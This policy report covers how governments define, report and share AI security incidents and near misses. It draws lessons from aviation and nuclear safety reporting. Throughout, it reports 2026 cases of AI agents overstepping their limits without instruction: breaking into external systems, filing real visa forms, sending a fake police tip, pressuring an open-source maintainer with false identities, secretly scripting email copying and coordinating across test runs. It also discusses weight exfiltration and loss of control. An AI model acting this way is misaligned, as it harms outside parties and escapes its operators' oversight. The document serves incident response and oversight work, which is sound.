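# Sharing Information on AI Security Incidents and Near Misses Between Governments

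## What counts as an AI security incident or a near miss?

Governments have long warned each other about dangers that cross borders. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require states to report even a single case of smallpox, and civil aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses both as precedents for artificial intelligence (AI), where similar arrangements are only now taking shape.

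Between July and October 2026, four frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) took unauthorised actions during training or testing. That count comes from a security-company executive in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, who adds that about half the cases reached an outside party. Some of these parties were in other countries, and their governments often heard weeks or months later. A government that hears in time can warn its own agencies and companies. Sharing is difficult because governments distrust each other, they and the companies owe duties of confidentiality, and a report on a cyber or biological event can help a reader repeat it. A more basic difficulty is that the people who would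 send and receive these reports do not yet mean the same thing by "incident".

### The basic terms

An *AI security incident* is an event in which an AI system, or someone using or attacking one, breaches security, causes serious harm, or threatens to cause it. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a harmful incident but failed, did no damage, or was stopped. Gomez and colleagues examined one case in which a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. They rated the severity of the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5, and the harm an intruder could have done at 4 to 5.

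A *control incident* occurs when a capable agent takes a significant action that breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight, without anyone directing it to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clear example. Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

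In a *misuse incident*, a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm or prepare to cause it, as in a state-sponsored espionage campaign that relied on AI. A *capability finding* is a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has done it. One example would be an evaluation in which a model gives useful help towards a biological weapon.

A control incident, such as one that leaves twenty visa forms unprocessed, can be far less serious than a "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) reserves that term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences.

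### Three official definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the broadest definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call an AI incident an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health;
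- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI *hazard* is defined in the same way as an incident, except that "could plausibly lead to" replaces "leads to". Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards. They also extend "harm to property" to include an organisation's financial and reputational losses, so a costly break-in at a company is an incident even if nobody is hurt.

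The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) incorporates these two definitions into a reporting form. The form has 29 items for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. One of the mandatory items is a severity scale that runs from hazard through serious incident to disaster, so the form can record a near miss. The framework complements national rules and does not itself require anyone to report.

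The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and uses a narrower definition. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in full, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

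The resemblance to the OECD text is deliberate. Perset and Aranda aligned their "serious AI incident" category with the draft Act, and the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the Act seeks to follow the OECD wherever possible. The differences matter more here. The Act's definition omits "series of events", and with it the OECD's explicit allowance for small incidents that add up to a serious one. It also omits harm to "communities". Read literally, a hospital network that goes down for two days and then recovers has not suffered an "irreversible" disruption. The most important difference is that the Act's definition of a serious incident has no counterpart to the OECD's hazard category.

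According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the company had to, since the event arguably produced none of the four results. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

The third definition comes from US guidance. On 16 October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, throughout. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",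 so an "SI control incident" is a control incident involving AI.

The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) requires one or more agents to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The definition therefore excludes behaviour that results from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads.

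The definition of a control incident does not mention harm, and the action "may or may not affect an external party". Similarly, a near miss is an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from the older legal term "cybersecurity incident", where the computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident.

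The OECD and the EU sort events by what happened to people and property, while the American agencies sort them by what the agent did. Each approach covers some events that the other misses. The visa applications are a clear example of a control incident but almost certainly not a serious incident in the EU. A spy service that uses an AI agent to steal files may well cause an OECD incident, but not a control incident, because the agent did what its operator told it to do.

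The executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document excludes prompt injection and addresses laboratories but not the organisations their agents harm. Excluding prompt injection makes sense for a developer looking for causes, since an agent that strays needs a different repair from one that an attacker has hijacked. It suits a foreign government less well, because often only an investigation can establish whether anyone instructed the agent, and the owner of the damaged system needs to know about the incident before then. NIST does not treat control incidents as the whole field. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a two-part update of its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

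### Three hard cases

| Case | OECD | EU AI Act | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a forbidden action and fails | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Control incident or near miss, depending on how far it got |
| A test shows that a model could help make a weapon | Probably a serious hazard | Not a serious incident | Neither |
| A thief has a copy of a model and has not used it | Probably a serious hazard | Probably not a serious incident | Neither |

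The failed attempt has a real example. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. (The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at most, so 10 in 122 is no failure rate for ordinary products.)

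This was a near miss if judged by harm, but it looks like a completed control incident if judged by conduct, because the agent had already left its exercise and approached a real project before the maintainer refused. If a firewall had blocked the agent's first message, the event would have been only a control near miss. Two governments could therefore classify the same event differently and both be correct. They could also disagree about what "significant" means in the American text, which leaves a common method of scoring severity to future work.

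Nothing went wrong in the weapons test in the ordinary sense, since testers asked a question and the model answered it. The American definition does not cover the test because the agent stayed within its task, and the European one does not because nobody has suffered harm. Only the OECD's definition of a hazard, as a "circumstance" that "could plausibly lead" to deaths, seems wide enough. Even that takes some interpretation, since Perset and Aranda say that a hazard is more than an AI model in general. Capability findings therefore need a name of their own, because they may be the most important thing one government could tell another and they fit badly into any system built around events.

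Gomez and colleagues propose escalating some cases before any harm is visible: a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. They argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The argument is strong for weapons help that a developer observes in real use, which is where they apply it, but weaker for a laboratory result, because the developer can often still hold back the model. Their framework also has gaps. In their test on ten cases, it classified an alleged ricin plot as "discard", meaning that no international response was necessary, even though they label the plot a near miss.

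The harm-based approach fails most clearly when a model is stolen. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot see how it is used. Yet Gomez and colleagues find that all four European categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights, and that California's law likewise counts the theft of weights only once someone has been hurt or property damaged. The American practices classify the incident by who copied the weights. Theft by a human is a conventional cybersecurity incident, while an AI agent copying the weights out without being told to would be a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to the risk of an agent doing this.

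### Early warnings and lesson reports

The term "incident report" covers two different documents. An *early warning* is a short message, sent within hours, that an incident is under way or has just occurred. It may contain little beyond who is affected and whom to call. A *lesson report* follows weeks later with causes and remedies, so that others can avoid a repeat. The after-action reports in the American practices belong to this second type, as does their supporting evidence, such as a replay of the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

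Confusing warnings with lesson reports causes delay, because the warning is held back until the investigation is finished. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

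Early warnings and lesson reports also face different obstacles. The sender of an early warning is unsure of the facts and may fear raising a false alarm or starting a public dispute with a government it does not trust. It also needs a contact address that someone monitors at night. Confidentiality matters less because the message contains little sensitive information. A lesson report is less urgent but contains much more sensitive information. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

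Lesson reports also raise the problem of dual-use knowledge, which people can use for protection or benefit but also for harm. For example, a defender needs an exact account of how an agent got past a defence in order to repair the weakness, but an attacker can follow the same account. A report's *sensitive detail* is the part that would help a reader repeat or worsen the harm, and an early warning can usually leave it out.

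### The path of a report

Suppose a developer in California finds that its AI agent has entered a company's servers through a flaw in widely used software. The developer tells the company and a US agency. The US agency tells the Japanese government, which warns Japanese firms that run the same software. The information passes from the developer or victim to its own government, then to another government, and then to companies in that country. Most of the prevention happens at the last step, when someone fixes the software.

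The first link in the chain depends on a reporting threshold, the severity or type of event at which a report becomes due. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act directs reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems to market surveillance authorities, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models answer to the AI Office. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the American practices, which call on developers to notify affected parties, make any legally required reports, and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Events that fall below the threshold, or that developers choose not to share, may never enter the chain, even if governments further along it are willing to share information.

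*Originator control* often applies to the later steps in sharing information. Under this rule, a recipient may pass information on only with the supplier's consent. This makes governments more willing to share, but it can also prevent a government that receives a warning from passing it to the companies that need it.

In practice, reports do not always take this route. OpenAI wrote to the Australian government directly, without going through an American agency. The British test began inside a government institute, which had to decide whom to tell. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor instead collects cases from the news, which gives every country the same record but leaves out failures that never become public.

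## How did governments learn of the incidents of 2026?

Governments learned of most of the 2026 incidents from the companies whose agents had caused them, and those companies had often taken weeks or months to notice them. The dates below come mainly from the developers' own accounts, which outsiders can check only in part, and from papers that an Australian minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. A dash marks a missing date.

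| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Government knew | Public | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, as an attack by an unknown party | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent); 11 September (email read) | 24 September | OpenAI |
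| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa forms | 19 in August 2025 or August 2026; one in May 2026 | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model collects Georgia vote counts without permission | — | — | About 5 October | 25 October | Apparently Anthropic |
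| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Late July | — (Google says it told federal authorities) | 18 September | Irregular, a testing firm |
| Agents stray during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | — | The institute ran the tests | Later in 2026 | The institute |

### One victim's announcement

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, but the company realised that both were probably investigating the same attack only on 20 July, after exchanging information with Hugging Face. OpenAI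 (2026) made this public on 21 July.

For five days, investigators had a complaint about an attack whose source was unknown. It is unclear whether any other part of the US government knew more. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office had not replied to similar questions by 23 July. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office.

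The date on which OpenAI "knew" is also less certain than it seems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble started in May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet against the rules. An alarm on 27 June led staff to a cybersecurity test, and those on call decided it could continue. Another alarm on 5 July led them to an internal system that agents had taken over. OpenAI took that system offline, warned the software's maker on 6 July, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the public internet on 8 July.

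Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Under the American definitions, each was a control incident or a near miss. The software's maker learned of a flaw in its product, but no government is known to have learned of any of these events. OpenAI's own incident-response leaders had not understood what the agents were doing.

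OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test records on 23 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs, and by the next day the company had found six in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's account does not mention telling any government.

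All three cases happened in or around a test environment supplied by Irregular, a firm that several developers use. Anthropic writes that Irregular did not know of the fault until Anthropic found it. Irregular then alerted the other developers in late July, which is how Google learned that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that breaches OpenAI and Meta disclosed came from the same tests.

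If these accounts are right, the news went from Hugging Face to OpenAI, from OpenAI's public statement to Anthropic, from Anthropic to Irregular, and from Irregular to Google in about two weeks. It did not pass through any government. The news spread this way because the companies shared a supplier and read each other's announcements, which are advantages that a public body in another country does not have.

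The later discoveries also trace back to July. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic found the visa forms and the Philadelphia tip in September, after widening its own review to milder cases. A good part of the year's record therefore exists because one company noticed an intruder and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI's own alarm of 19 July might eventually have led to the same discoveries, but most of the other victims whose reactions are known had noticed nothing.

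### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Medicare case is the only one in which outsiders can follow a warning through a government hour by hour. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines had entered a portal for health statistics run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the interval that has become attached to the case, 84 days from the breach to the email. The count mixes two calendars, since 18 June is the American date of the breach and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. On one clock it is 83. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) prints 18 July for the breach, against every other account.)

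Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled on 23 November, which show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done, a delay that better monitoring would have shortened. It then chose to wait at least 29 more days before telling anyone in Australia.

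Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that decision to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to "understand more of the facts" first, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and promised immediate notice in future.

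The extra month did not bring certainty. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, twelve days after the email. The list of affected sites also kept changing. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which covers the announcement of 24 September, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named three other sites the agent might have touched, and that his deputy, Richard Marles, called those contacts "entirely normal". By the hearing, less than two weeks later, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state sites.

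The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address where the public can report security problems. The inbox attracted hoaxes, and staff checked it once a day. They read the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency's testers confirmed the weakness. At 5.26 p.m. that day, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence service. The portal went offline at 6 p.m.

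Gallagher's advisers heard about the incident on 17 September. The national cybersecurity coordinator and the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute also learned of it that day, after someone in Gallagher's office texted Services Australia to ask whether anybody had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia's security chief replied that his team had so far concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

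That is a reasonable answer from someone who has received a report of a software weakness. Services Australia had marked the incident as low in impact, and Marles later told the public much the same. But staff handling an ordinary weakness have little reason to call an AI institute, the prime minister or a foreign government. The event was important to people outside the agency because an AI agent had done it without instructions, which made no difference to the repair.

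The delay mattered mainly because someone other than OpenAI's agent could have used the weakness, which stayed open for 88 days after the breach. For at least 34 of those days, OpenAI knew about it and the portal's owner either did not know or had not yet acted. Nothing suggests that anyone else used it. A two-line early warning sent to a person instead of an inbox on 12 August would have allowed Services Australia to close the portal a month sooner.

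OpenAI's publication policy only partly explains the silence. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning cases in which a model takes actions that its users did not intend, along with six reports. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Those reasons justify a delay in telling the public about an unfixed weakness, but not in telling the party that has to fix it.

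Once Australian officials knew of the breach, they also wanted time before it became public. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff saw news of the six reports and asked whether the Medicare breach would be next. The security chief answered that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then two weeks had passed since the email, during which other governments with similar portals had no public warning to act on.

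The inquiry also gathered information. Under questioning, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Governments rarely learn this from incident reports, because companies don't file a report when they find no incident. Australia learned it by summoning the companies, which it did only after a scandal.

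### What American agencies heard

Public bodies in the United States waited just as long, though the agents and the affected systems were in the same country. On 18 July an Anthropic model under test came across a website for tips about an unsolved murder, made up a sighting and submitted it. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it. Philadelphia police said that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told them nine days later, on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

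The visa forms are harder to date. PJ Media, an opinion site citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. PJ Media's version seems more likely, because it cites an official and gives a separate year for each batch. If it is correct, the State Department had forms for about 14 months without knowing that software had filed them, since a clerk can't tell from an incomplete application that an AI agent left it unfinished.

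Accounts of when Anthropic gave notice also differ slightly. The State Department official said that Anthropic called on Thursday 8 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a unit that oversees AI safety, said the company contacted it on 9 October about incidents "discovered in late September". The unit announced the same day that companies must notify affected parties, but did not say what happens to companies that do not. Either way, Anthropic reported within roughly one to three weeks of finding the forms, while OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia about a more serious event.

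Anthropic's report of 9 October mentioned websites run by federal, state and local agencies but named none of them, at the request of some of the affected parties. Public bodies, too, may prefer to keep an incident quiet, and Georgia is the clearest case. Anthropic told the White House and the office of Georgia's secretary of state that its model had collected aggregate vote counts without permission. It says the model did not enter the voter registration system or pull any individual's record. Trump administration officials urged the state to disclose the incident, but it did not, according to a source quoted by Axios and cited in The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*. The public learned of the incident about three weeks after the state did, when Anthropic confirmed it to Axios.

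The Gemini intrusions also became public through a journalist. Google had known about them since late July but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, about seven weeks later. According to the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, the company reasoned that the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google says it told the three companies and federal authorities, but it has not named the companies.

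Google argues, in effect, that a near miss needs no public report. The argument has some force, since private notice prompts the owners to change a password. But the intrusions came from a fault in a test environment that at least four developers had used, and outsiders could see the fault's extent only after all of them had spoken publicly. If federal authorities heard from Google in July or August, they could have worked out its extent sooner than the public did. Nothing released so far indicates whether they did.

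### Across borders

The Medicare breach is the only confirmed case of one country's AI agent entering another government's system. Hugging Face is an American company, and the visa, Philadelphia and Georgia cases were domestic. The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered and the three that Gemini entered are anonymous, so their countries are unknown. One of Anthropic's models also published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it, and the locations of those systems are unknown too.

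In the British tests, unlike the other incidents, a government body, the AI Security Institute, was running the agents, so it did not have to wait for a company to tell it what had happened. The tests began four days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. It then had to find and tell the outsiders its agents had approached, as a developer would.

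The known cases are probably a small part of the total. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and that number may grow because the company is still searching records that go back to November 2025. TechRadar reported roughly 30 disclosed cases across four developers. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one case can affect many organisations and some contacts may have been trivial. Even so, dozens of organisations seem to have received private notices about incidents that have never been publicly linked to them. It is not known how many of these organisations are outside the United States or how many told their own governments.

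No government is publicly known to have warned another about any of these incidents. In the Medicare case, some evidence suggests that no government warned Australia. The ASD heard of the breach from Services Australia on 15 September and contacted OpenAI's Australian office the next day "to gain more context". The ASD has close ties with its American counterpart, so it probably would not have needed to start with OpenAI if the US government had already passed on the details. The most likely explanation is that the US government did not know about the breach, since OpenAI had written to Services Australia directly.

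In the other cases, the absence of public evidence that one government warned another means little. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies routinely warn each other in private, usually on the condition that the recipient does not reveal the warning. A successful warning is even less likely to become public, because a ministry that closes a weak portal in time has no breach to announce. American agencies may have alerted several allies after 21 July, and some of those allies may have found and fixed problems as a result. It is also possible that no government warned another.

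What the public knows about how governments handled these notices depends on which records are released. In Australia, papers released after a senator's request showed that OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Without the request, the public would know that OpenAI was slow, but not about these delays within the government. Other governments may have handled their own notices no better. A similar request would probably not have produced a message from a foreign intelligence service, because governments routinely withhold such documents.

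## Does sharing near misses prevent repeats?

Sharing near misses can prevent repeats, but only if recipients act on the reports. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with such reports, and in both fields some warnings reached the right office but led to no changes. Near misses are worth reporting because they often have the same causes as accidents and differ mainly in luck. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore argues that attention to events with little or no consequence can prevent worse ones.

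### From a failure to a remedy

A report has to pass through five steps before it prevents anything, and it can get stuck at each of them.

1. *Someone notices the failure.* Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching through old test records.
2. *Someone finds the cause.* This takes good records, and even those may not settle the matter. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects a cause but is "uncertain", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.
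3. *Someone recognises that others have the same problem.* Irregular, the testing firm, could do this quickly in July because it knew which other developers used its test environment. A government that hears about a single break-in has no such customer list.
4. *Someone sends the remedy to those who need it.* The message may land in an inbox that staff check once a day, or a confidentiality rule may stop it inside a ministry.
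5. *The recipient applies the remedy.* This costs time and money, and an organisation that has not yet had the accident can easily put it off.

Sharing prevents a repeat only if all five of these steps work. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 33% of the time (0.8^5). A channel that never failed to deliver a message would raise this only to 41%. Guaranteeing that someone also spotted the common cause would raise it to 51%. The 80% is invented, but similar numbers give the same pattern. An agreement to share does little about failures that nobody notices or remedies that nobody applies.

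### What pooling adds

The best argument for pooling test results is that it makes rare failures easier to detect. Suppose a failure shows up in 0.5% of test runs. An AI security institute that carries out 120 runs will see it at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^120, or about 45%. If five institutes each carry out 120 runs and pool the results, the probability rises to 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95%.

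Part of this gain would exist without sharing, since there is a 95% chance that at least one of the five institutes sees the failure either way. But without sharing, only about two of them on average will know of it, and they won't know about each other. Pooling also makes it easier to tell a pattern from a fluke, because a single institute has about a 12% chance of seeing the failure at least twice, while the pool has about an 80% chance.

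The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, the systems are similar and the records are kept honestly. The table shows how the same invented example changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the example | One institute sees the failure | Five institutes that pool see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95% |
| Institutes overlook or withhold half of the failures | 26% | 78% |
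| Only two of the five test a model with the fault | 45% for those two, 0% for the rest | 70% |
| Runs fail together in batches of 20 | 3% | 14% |

Independence between test runs matters most here, because if one agent's discovery spreads to 19 others, 20 runs give testers little more information than one. That independence has already failed. OpenAI expected the agents in its July tests to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and shared their discoveries, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

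Pooling is also most useful for failures that are neither common nor extremely rare. In the British tests, agents strayed in about 8% of runs, so any institute would almost certainly notice the problem on its own. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500. Five institutes with 600 runs in total would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. For failures that rare, governments need developers' records far more than each other's.

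### Aviation's two million reports

American aviation began to collect reports of near misses systematically after the warning from one failed to prevent a crash. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared it only within the company. The pilots' association AOPA says instead that United did report the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did not know what to do with the information.

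The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to NASA than to the regulator that can suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report voluntarily. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. The staff then remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original report.

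A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension when four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
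- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days.

People trust this arrangement enough to use it heavily. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, bringing the total to 2,068,784 by the end of that year. Linda Connell, then the programme's director, said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in its first million reports, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012).

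Few reports lead to an alert. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports, and it cannot make anyone act on an alert. Many of the resulting fixes are modest. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for pavement in use. Connell credits the reporting system with a much bigger change, the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight.

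It is harder to establish whether the system has reduced accidents. NASA's briefing gives the number of reports, alerts and studies but does not estimate how many accidents they prevented. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety, because people choose whether to file one. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA took a surge in reports in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, but more dangerous flying could equally cause a rise. American airlines became extremely safe while the system was running, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed over those decades, so the safety record alone doesn't show how much the reports contributed.

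*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides the most direct evidence on learning. It compares each airline with itself over time, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, which supports the idea that one organisation can learn from another's failure. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

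Madsen and his colleagues did not test ASRS itself, and their method cannot rule out every other explanation, but their result gives reason to doubt that a database of near misses prevents accidents by itself. Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those that seem benign may be "slipping through the cracks". Many AI control incidents also seem benign. For example, few people would be alarmed by twenty incomplete visa applications, but they might be alarmed by the same tendency in an agent with access to a payment system.

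A large amount of data on near misses can accumulate without preventing an accident. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, later found that commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other 15,214 times in 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

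FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators later told a hearing the near-collisions had been reviewed case by case, which helps to explain why the common danger went unrecognised. After a near miss in 2013, the FAA did receive a recommendation to move helicopter traffic away from the airport but did not act on it, according to The Daily Record's *Fatal midair collision in DC result of ‘multitude of errors’, NTSB says* (2026). The NTSB included both failures in its finding on the probable cause, along with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

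Near-miss reporting can still be useful. Investigators study collisions that happened, so they do not see the ones that reports prevented. But the Washington case undermines the assumption that more reports mean more safety. For several years the FAA had access to thousands of records about one stretch of airspace and did not move the route. The records were all domestic, so distrust between governments was not an obstacle.

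### Nuclear power's repeat events

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear power is also the closer precedent for sharing between governments, because its reports routinely cross borders.

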